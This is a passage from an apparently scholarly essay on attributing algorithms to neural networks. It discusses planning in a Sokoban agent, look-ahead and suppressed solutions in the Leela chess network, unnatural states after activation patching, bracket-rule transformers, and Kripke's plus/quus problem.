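To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the agent acts on its plan, it should now solve the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route, with 200 levels of each type.

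| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns used as a baseline often sent the agent the long way too, perhaps by making the short route unattractive. Their effects varied a lot, and for the agent's route the standard deviation across the five patterns was more than 30 points in every layer. The edits to the agent's route clearly beat the baseline, but the result for the box's route in the first layer is much less decisive. After successful edits, the probes also showed the network forming a plan along the long route, as we would expect if the edits worked by changing the plan.

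These levels were simple and made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection. When they edited the planned direction of a box at its current square, the agent pushed it in the new direction 49.3 per cent of the time. The equivalent edit to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, although probes could read that direction fairly well.

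Many of the failed edits would have stranded a box against a wall, and the network did not make those moves. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5 per cent of the time for boxes. But if three independent attempts each worked 49.3 per cent of the time, at least one would work about 87 per cent of the time, so the 82.5 per cent figure could come just from having more attempts.

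The claim that the network plans internally also led to a correct prediction about the effect of a change outside the network. The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although it receives a small penalty for every move. If it does this to gain time for planning, giving it time in another way should make the circles unnecessary. Six forced pauses at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each circle with a pause of the same length, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

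These experiments support the claim that the network makes plans and acts on them, but they don't show how it makes those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned a value to each of several plans and chose the best, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense.

### From a plan to a procedure

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to describe how the same network builds its plans. They didn't need probes, because individual channels represent the routes. For example, a channel for "box moves right" is active on the squares from which a box will go right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which represent the routes of boxes or of the agent.

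The network updates these channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, so that activity on one square can affect its neighbours. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network plans as follows:

1. **Start.** Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels copy this activity to the next square along, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Kernels that continue straight on have larger weights than those that turn, so routes turn mainly when something blocks them.
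3. **Stop.** Walls and targets add negative activity, which prevents the route from running past them.
4. **Prune.** If a route reaches a dead end, the negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it, so that another route can take over.
5. **Choose.** Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.
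6. **Act.** Further channels pick out the planned move at the agent's square and pass it to the output.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The network stores the later push in long-term channels and transfers it to the short-term channels after the first push.

This attribution is much more specific than "it plans", and it implies predictions about particular parts of the network. For example, erasing the path channels' memory from earlier moves should harm the agent's play more than erasing the other channels' memory. Making the negative activity at a dead end positive should stop the route from fading. The table shows what Taufeeque and colleagues found.

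| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory of all 59 path channels | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Erase the memory of 37 path channels chosen at random | Solve rate falls by 41.3% |
| Erase the memory of the 37 other channels | Solve rate falls by 10.5% |
| Edit the box channels to cause a different move | Works in 86.3% of cases |
| Edit the agent channels to cause a different move | Works in 53.2% of cases |
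| Make a dead end positive in the long-term channels | Route stays active in 85.1% of cases |
| Make a dead end positive in the short-term channels | Route stays active in 48.9% of cases |

The second row rules out that the path channels matter more just because there are more of them. But these first three results concern where the network stores its plan, and they would probably look similar if it built the plan by some other method. Edits to the box channels succeeded slightly more often than the probe edits in the earlier work, on the same lenient measure of whether any alternative move worked. Edits to the channels that pass on the next move worked about 99 per cent of the time, but this is little evidence about planning because those channels are close to the output.

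The dead-end test is more informative because it targets one step of the procedure. The long-term channels behaved largely as predicted, but the short-term channels did so only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain this by saying that negative activity in the short-term channels also comes from the competition between routes. This is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They suggest that leaving out such cases would raise the figure, which someone could check.

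### Making the network choose the longer route

Another test separates the attributed procedure from a simpler rule, "find the shortest route for each box". In ordinary levels the two nearly always predict the same route, because a short route takes fewer steps to build and so connects the box to its target first. If the network follows the attributed procedure, it favours short routes only because they connect first, so it should choose a long route if that route has a head start.

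Taufeeque and colleagues tried this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory before the first move, each with two squares missing. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activity and won. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won. The rule "find the shortest route" predicts only the second result. The test is very well designed, but it used only one level.

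The competition between routes is also some evidence against Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier view that the network doesn't compare plans. They liken the strength of a route to an estimate of its value, and they call the network a learned optimizer in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. But the strength of a route does not reflect its length, so if it is an estimate of value, it leaves out part of the training reward, the 0.1 points that the game deducts for every move.

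### Boards larger than those in training

The network trained only on ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls, with four boxes. Its kernels can work on a board of any size, so a network that builds routes square by square might be able to plan on larger ones. But its final part accepts only a fixed number of activations, so it can't handle other board sizes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced this part with simple probes that read the next move from the activations. On ordinary levels, the probes chose the same move as the original network about 78 per cent of the time.

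The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than ten squares in both directions, or 13 per cent. Even among levels in the same collections that were no larger than its training boards, it solved only 45 per cent. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes seen in training. A network that had only memorised responses to complete boards would be unlikely to do this.

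The network also failed clearly in a simple zig-zag corridor, where it solved boards up to 15 by 15 but none larger, however much time it had to compute. The later work's explanation is that the activity representing a route fades as the route gets longer, because training never required the kernels to sustain a route across so many squares. If so, strengthening the kernels should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, and the network then solved the zig-zag on boards up to 25 by 25.

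They also used a winding level in which the network has to back out of a dead end. The original network solved it at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30, and the strengthened one solved it at 40 by 40. They give the factor as 1.4 in one place and 1.2 in another, but their detailed account shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably right.

Repairing a failure in this way strongly supports the idea that fading caused it. It is less clear that the kernels in the described procedure are the full explanation. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened only the kernels of the path channels, the network did not improve as much. They also chose the successful method after trying several others.

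By the prediction criterion, this is one of the most successful attributions of an algorithm to a trained agent. It covers changes to the board, the memory and the weights, and it correctly predicted behaviour that a simpler rule got wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds. But the attribution is still some way from fully meeting the criterion, because most of the tests check one step at a time, some used a single level, and several lack a strong baseline. A fuller test would involve writing the six steps as a separate program, using it to predict every move on unfamiliar boards, and comparing its predictions with those of an ordinary Sokoban solver that always takes short routes.

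Such a program would currently make many mistakes. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the procedure doesn't specify when the network will switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues could not identify the role of 21 channels. The attribution therefore explains the network's route-finding for a box much better than its choice of which box to push next.

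### States the network never enters

Any internal intervention may put the network into a state that no input would produce. If the network then behaves unexpectedly, the attribution may still be right about how it normally works. For example, the tidy network for comparing pairs gave the wrong answer when we set one of its units to 1,000, even though it did run the attributed circuit.

Patching can put a network in a state that never occurs naturally, even when the patched values come from real runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple case. Suppose two activations describe a network's state, and the states that occur naturally fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. If we take the first number from one and the second from the other,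 we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, although each number occurs naturally on its own. Grant and colleagues also found that three common types of intervention moved real networks away from their natural states.

This may have happened in Sokoban. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan at one square, the activations for the other squares still encoded the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction may have made the network malfunction, which would explain some of the failed edits and why the network usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. Bush and colleagues' edits along a whole route were more consistent and generally worked better, but they were tested on easier levels, so the comparison doesn't show whether consistency made the difference.

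An unnatural state can also make a false attribution pass. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit that answers A if any of its three final units is active, and B otherwise. One of these units computes

max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4).

The natural inputs for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit is zero for all four, so the circuit never uses it. Suppose we try to turn a B input into an A input by adding the average difference between the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5, the other two units are zero, and the circuit outputs A. The edit therefore produces the predicted answer through a unit that plays no part in normal operation.

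One reply is that an unnatural state is often harmless. If the difference doesn't affect later layers, the network will behave just as it would have in a natural state. Whether the difference matters depends on the claim. The pathway an edit uses may not matter for steering an agent, but it does matter for learning how the agent normally chooses.

Researchers can also make edits more natural. Grant and colleagues trained an alignment map for a language model and penalised it for moving edited states away from natural ones. A small penalty kept the edits closer to natural states, and they worked as often as they did without it. In simple artificial tasks, maps trained to stay close to natural states also worked better on cases unlike those used to fit them. Staying close to natural states reduces the danger that an edit will activate an unused pathway, but doesn't rule it out, because even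 a small departure can activate one.

The objection that an edit is unnatural is compatible with the prediction criterion, which asks for changes of a new kind. Moving the cheese also puts a network into states that never arose in training, but the world can produce those states, so we want to know what the network does in them. If no possible input could produce a state, the network's behaviour in that state matters only as evidence about its parts. Anyone who attributes an algorithm to a network should therefore state which internal changes the attribution covers. Otherwise, they could defend it by dismissing every failed edit as unnatural. That defence is much stronger if a more natural version of the same edit succeeds, or if a random edit of the same size causes the same breakdown.

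Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often edits succeed for the wrong reason in practice. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence but could become active after an edit. Liu and Chen then switched them off again to find out which successful edits had depended on them. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

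In this task, two standard measures of how far an edit had moved the network from its natural states were worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Those edits tended to stay closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Methods that search for an effective edit were especially prone to relying on planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their usual behaviour, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes relied mainly on them. In the smallest model, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, and the edits still worked almost as often.

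Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in models without planted pathways. After each successful edit, they forced later units back into their normal ranges and checked how much of the effect disappeared. At most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard edits depended heavily on units outside those ranges. The main exception was searches barred from using the most obvious directions in the activations. In one model, about 30 per cent of the successes from these searches on a grammar task depended heavily on out-of-range units, which suggests but doesn't prove that they used a wrong pathway.

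The low figure for standard edits is evidence against only one kind of error, in which individual units go outside their normal ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong successes of this kind. It caught at most 2.6 per cent when every unit stayed within its range but the combination was unusual, like the point (1, 1) outside the disc.

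## Can an algorithm be present without predicting behaviour, or behaviour be predicted without it?

When researchers edited the plan inside the Sokoban network, the agent usually changed its moves, so evidence about the network's internal workings was also evidence about its behaviour. But a chess network can work out a winning line and then play a different move. A pattern inside a network can also help researchers predict the network's answers to unfamiliar inputs without helping to produce those answers.

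### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that receives a position and, in one pass through 15 layers, gives each legal move a probability. Playing this way, it has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns such as forks, or by computing what will happen a few moves later.

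In many positions a good pattern-matcher and a planner would choose the same move, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that seem to require calculation. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move, and a network that looks ahead has to consider it before moving the knight.

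The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether h4 matters. For each puzzle they found a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the normal run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. (If a move has probability p, its log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) This drop would take a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching even the most influential of the squares that play no special part in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

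Two other experiments gave similar evidence. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, which give each pair of positions an attention weight. Jenner and colleagues found a head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. They also trained a probe that predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

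The evidence for look-ahead is strong, but only for puzzles of this kind. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the first two moves end on the same square, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

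Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines and to pairs of rival lines. A probe could sometimes read even the seventh move, though with low accuracy. In 609 positions where the network was about equally likely to start either of two good lines, patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. We would expect this if the network weighs the later consequences of both lines.

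But the effects depended heavily on which moves ended on the same square and on whether the line led to checkmate. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square, and much less in other three-move puzzles. It isn't obvious why a procedure that simply tried out moves in order would vary like this. Cruz says the evidence can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

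### Solutions lost before the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which moves the same network would play if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and passed the activations to the part of the network that selects moves. Play generally became stronger as more layers contributed, from a rating of 351 with none to 2,268 with all fifteen.

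Sandmann and colleagues used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the full network did not. They also found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Checkmate follows in 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in about half of those it is two turns away.

Repeating the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions showed the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single attention weight again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Probes read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The puzzles had not been chosen for signs of look-ahead.

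Most of the forgotten solutions (87.3 per cent) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they used ordinary positions to estimate which change in the activations makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in a late layer in the opposite direction. At the strength that worked best on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten solutions.

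This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, since random changes of the same kind helped much less. It is weaker evidence that the network had already found each recovered move by looking ahead. In the general set, the same intervention recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so a less cautious network will solve more of them even where it had not already found the answer. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that caution was suppressing some solutions the network had found.

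Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single attention weight moved it out of first place in only 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. Other pathways may carry the same information, but the network may have found some of these moves through simpler pattern recognition.

A further test ruled out one other explanation, that the network was playing as it had been trained to. Leela's network is trained to imitate the results of a search, and on the forgotten puzzles that search gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average. Training on these positions would therefore have favoured the winning move, though they probably never came up.

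Something similar seems to happen in a newer Leela network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where White can give checkmate immediately, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and a higher one to a pawn capture. Removing the white pawn in front of White's king, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board but ablating the internal feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 per cent.

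The agreement between the environment change and the internal intervention is less impressive than it looks, because ablating the feature is almost the same as removing the pawn. The feature is in the first layer and does little except detect the player's own pawns. Lin and colleagues think the network overrates defence in this position. But when they tested one link in their explanation by making another square look vulnerable, the probability of the pawn capture fell only from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent.

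### What does "it looks ahead" predict?

The forgotten puzzles don't show that "it looks ahead" was an empty claim. Suppose it means that the network represents later moves of the best line and that these representations make the first move more likely. It is then a claim about part of the network, and it predicts the effects of patching and ablation. Those predictions held in thousands of new positions that Jenner and colleagues had deliberately left out.

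Now suppose it means that the network plays the move its look-ahead finds. This was wrong in every forgotten puzzle. We can score it as we scored the rules in the twenty-maze example. The network played the winning move in 73 per cent of the solved and forgotten puzzles combined. A forecaster who gave that move a probability of 0.9 each time would gain 0.85 bits over a coin flip for each solved puzzle and lose 2.32 bits for each forgotten one, for an average gain of almost zero. A forecaster who said 0.73 would gain about 0.16 bits per puzzle. These figures depend on how the researchers selected the puzzles, so we can't infer from them how often look-ahead decides Leela's moves in ordinary games.

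A better attribution might be "look ahead, but mark down moves that seem risky". In the general set, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones, so the odds of forgetting a solution rather than playing it are about 3.8 times as high when it involves a sacrifice. The clause about risk therefore helps predict what the network will do, although sacrifices may also be harder to find. We could check this with new pairs of equally difficult puzzles, one solved by a sacrifice and the other by a quiet move.

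None of these experiments goes far from normal chess. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) went further with a different network, trained to imitate chess moves. The network followed the rules reliably even in very unusual positions. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and to Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns. Against players on Lichess, though, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at standard chess. Chess960 would be a useful test for Leela too, because the pieces still move in the usual way, so look-ahead should work as well as before, while memorised patterns should be less useful.

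### Two rules for brackets

In chess, researchers found a mechanism and then asked how much it could tell them about behaviour. Li and colleagues instead set out to predict behaviour, and only afterwards checked whether the patterns they had used were part of the mechanism. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings:

- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
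- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. After each symbol, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The counting rule accepts the string because this difference ends at zero, but the nesting rule rejects it because the difference drops below zero at the third symbol.

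| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ((() | Training | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| ))() | Training | Reject | Reject | Reject |
|)( | New | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| )()( | New | Accept | Reject | Reject |

All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those they were trained on, but they disagreed widely on 1,000 new strings that satisfied only the counting rule. The networks differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their random seeds, and their weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while networks with two or three could lean towards either rule.

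The last column of the table shows a third rule that nobody had planned for. On the new strings, 18 networks accepted everything that began with an opening bracket and rejected everything else. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. They can't have followed this rule on the training strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training, which the networks later learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones.

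The two main rules describe some networks only roughly. Only 28 of the 270 networks rejected at least 90 per cent of the new strings, and three rejected all of them, as the nesting rule requires.

### A sign of the rule that may work against it

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the attention heads. At the end of a string, each head distributes its attention over the earlier symbols. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all the others. They searched for these heads using only strings like those in training, which include badly nested strings that both rules reject.

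Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject more than half of the new strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so looking for the head would miss nearly a third of them. Rejecting more than half of the strings is a lenient standard for following the nesting rule.

A good baseline predictor here would use only the network's training settings. Li and colleagues compared the two predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested the predictors separately on new networks trained with familiar settings and on networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not seen.

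| Information used | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, the network's depth and weight decay gave a better prediction than its attention patterns. With new settings, depth and weight decay were barely better than guessing, while the attention patterns remained useful. The comparison with new settings is closer to what the prediction criterion requires.

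Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. If the nesting patterns help a network follow the nesting rule, this change should make it follow the rule less closely. It did so in networks whose heads focused on the badly nested positions in the new strings. But networks whose heads focused on the other positions followed the rule more closely. These heads were just as good a sign of the nesting rule, even though they had made the networks follow it less closely.

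For this result, however, the researchers classified the heads by what they did on the new strings, whereas the original predictions relied on what they did on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads identified as the second kind on familiar strings switched to the badly nested positions on the new strings. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, spreading attention evenly tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. A pattern can therefore accompany a rule and interfere with it, but most of the patterns behind the original predictions may have been helping the rule.

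A second task gives a simpler example of a pattern that predicts behaviour without seeming to cause it. Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, a network could succeed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which networks would follow the main-clause rule, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed the networks' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

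The heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or other parts of the network may take over after ablation. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetic studies that have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change that response. Similarly, training that leads a network to one rule may also produce a recognisable attention pattern. But training with a penalty on that pattern might remove it but leave the rule, and predictions based on the pattern would then fail.

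### Using causes to predict mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that the features a model actually uses are the most reliable guide to its behaviour. They tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly on five tasks. They changed the inputs to each task in two ways, choosing changes that made the model less accurate.

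One task was to complete sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the hypothesised algorithm keeps track of whether the giver is the first or second person named. Huang and colleagues' most successful method works as follows:

1. On familiar sentences, find a linear alignment map that locates this variable in the model.
2. Run the model on a new sentence, for instance one with names from another language.
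3. Copy the variable's state from that run into several familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
4. If the model now gives the names that the algorithm predicts, conclude that it probably completed the new sentence correctly too.

They compared this transplant test with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe on the last token of the prompt, a common choice when nobody knows which activations matter. The table gives AUROC scores for four of the ten changes, using the best version of each method. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

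| Task and change | Transplant test | Confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Check whether a price is in a given range, different currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Follow an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

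The transplant test was the best method for eight of the ten changes and scored 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods on average. Its advantage was largest on the first two tasks in the table, where earlier researchers had worked out the model's algorithm in some detail. On unchanged exam questions it scored 0.785, slightly below confidence, which scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover so many subjects that they share little more than the multiple-choice format.

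Some activations in earlier layers had a strong causal effect on the model's answers but were poor at predicting its mistakes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Likewise, if we took the presence of look-ahead as a sign that Leela would play the right move, we would be wrong about all the forgotten chess puzzles.

These findings don't contradict Li and colleagues', because the two teams predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted which rule each would follow on new strings, without running any of them on those strings. A by-product of training can help with such predictions. Huang and colleagues judged which of one model's answers were right. They had to run the model on each new input first, so their method checks answers rather than forecasting them. It can show whether an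 algorithm applies to a particular input, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give when it fails.

The competition organised by Štefánik and colleagues combines the two problems. Entrants will have to make predictions for at least eight models across many mathematical problems, so both by-products of training and causal features might help them.

### The true mechanism or a useful prediction?

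Realists think a successful scientific theory describes things that really exist, while instrumentalists think it is only a tool for predicting what we observe. When someone attributes an algorithm such as look-ahead to Leela, a realist asks whether its steps really occur inside Leela, and an instrumentalist asks whether the description leads to good predictions. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. They treat nesting as part of their scientific model of the networks and do not insist that any particular head carries it out.

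The chess results give realists some support, because look-ahead seems to be a real process in the network that continues even when the network plays a different move. The mistake was to treat a true account of this one process as an account of the whole policy. A realist can fix this by adding the late layers' preference for safety, but the account is still incomplete because Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the network implements this preference.

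Joshi and colleagues propose a test that should appeal to realists. If an interpretation has found a real mechanism, it should predict behaviour after controlled changes that preserve the mechanism and break competing shortcuts. The forgotten puzzles preserve look-ahead but do not remove caution, which competes with it. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened caution, the network played the winning move in most of these puzzles.

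A realist could blame any failed prediction on a competing mechanism that nobody had disabled. To avoid this, we need to identify the competitor independently and predict what will happen without it. Sandmann and colleagues partly did this by estimating the direction for caution from ordinary positions, though they used puzzles to choose how strongly to apply it.

An instrumentalist can accept all of this without deciding whether look-ahead is real. "It looks ahead" helps predict the effects of patching, helps less in predicting moves, and helps more with both when combined with "but it prefers safe moves". A chess coach who studied only the network's final moves might well notice the many missed sacrifices and suspect caution. A realist might reply that nobody would have thought to reduce the network's caution from those moves alone, but that seems too strong. The coach would, however, have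 had no reason to think the network had found the winning moves before choosing safer ones.

The bracket experiments fit instrumentalism better, because they show that a prediction can succeed even when the person using it is wrong or undecided about what the predictive pattern does. But AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 with new training settings, which lends some support to the realist's worry that nobody knows when such a pattern will stop working. Huang and colleagues' results also support realism, since knowing what the model uses helped most where the inputs had changed. But those results come mainly from one model and from tasks that researchers had already studied closely, and an instrumentalist can accept them as a practical reason to look for causes.

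### Is one kind of change enough?

A claim that an agent follows an algorithm can meet the prediction criterion through environment changes alone or internal interventions alone, but the results then support only conclusions within that scope. Success with internal interventions on Leela did not carry over to its choice of move, and correctly predicting answers about brackets did not show what the attention heads were doing.

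| Claim | Changes needed to test it |
|---|---|
| This network will accept new strings with equal numbers of brackets | New strings |
| Later moves in the best line affect Leela's choice | Patching or ablation |
| Leela plays the move that its look-ahead finds | New positions, with patching or ablation in the same positions |

Testing the last claim requires both new positions and internal changes, because the claim is about how the move is produced as well as which move it is. A good pattern-matcher could pass a test that used only new positions, and a test that used only internal changes could miss the layers that override look-ahead. We also need to make both kinds of change in the same positions, since look-ahead might decide the move in some puzzles and pattern recognition in others.

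Observers can learn something about an agent's algorithm without looking inside it. Adams and Dickinson changed only the value of a rat's food, and this was enough to count against the idea that a stored habit controlled its lever pressing. But changing the environment can't distinguish algorithms that always produce the same behaviour, like the two ways of adding 47 and 35.

At least two procedures carry out the nesting rule. One keeps a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and rejects the string if the count ever falls below zero or doesn't end at zero. The other repeatedly deletes any "()" and accepts the string if nothing is left. They agree on every string, so we could not tell which one a network uses even if all of Li and colleagues' predictions were correct.

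An internal intervention could tell the two procedures apart. For the string "()))", the running count is 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the first procedure rejects it. If we found where a network stored this count and added two at every position, the count would become 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the network should accept the string. A network that deletes pairs would have no such count to change.

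## How much do passed and failed predictions establish?

Even if a bracket network accepts the string, as predicted, after we add two to its running count, it might count only in strings of up to forty brackets and accept everything longer. A test with fifty brackets could rule that out, but not the same procedure with a limit of sixty.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the argument. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. They work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic tells them that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" they have always meant a different function, quus:

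x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic grants them perfect memory and lets them cite any fact about their mind or past behaviour, then asks which fact makes it true that they meant plus.

They might answer that they learned a general method, which is to count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count them all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic replies that perhaps by "count" they meant "quount", a non-standard reading that also fits everything they have done. The same doubt applies to any rule we use to interpret another rule.

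Part of Kripke's question is what people ought to answer, given what they meant. We can leave that part aside, because an algorithm attribution is only a claim about what an agent will do. But any finite set of answers still fits indefinitely many rules. If a network gives 125 for 68 + 57, this refutes quus with a limit of 57. The result supports quus with a limit of 1,000 exactly as much as it supports plus, and the two rules will fit the results equally well until someone tests a larger number.

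### Can we just run the network?

One reply to the sceptic is that a person means plus if they are disposed to give the sum whenever asked. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all of a person's dispositions.

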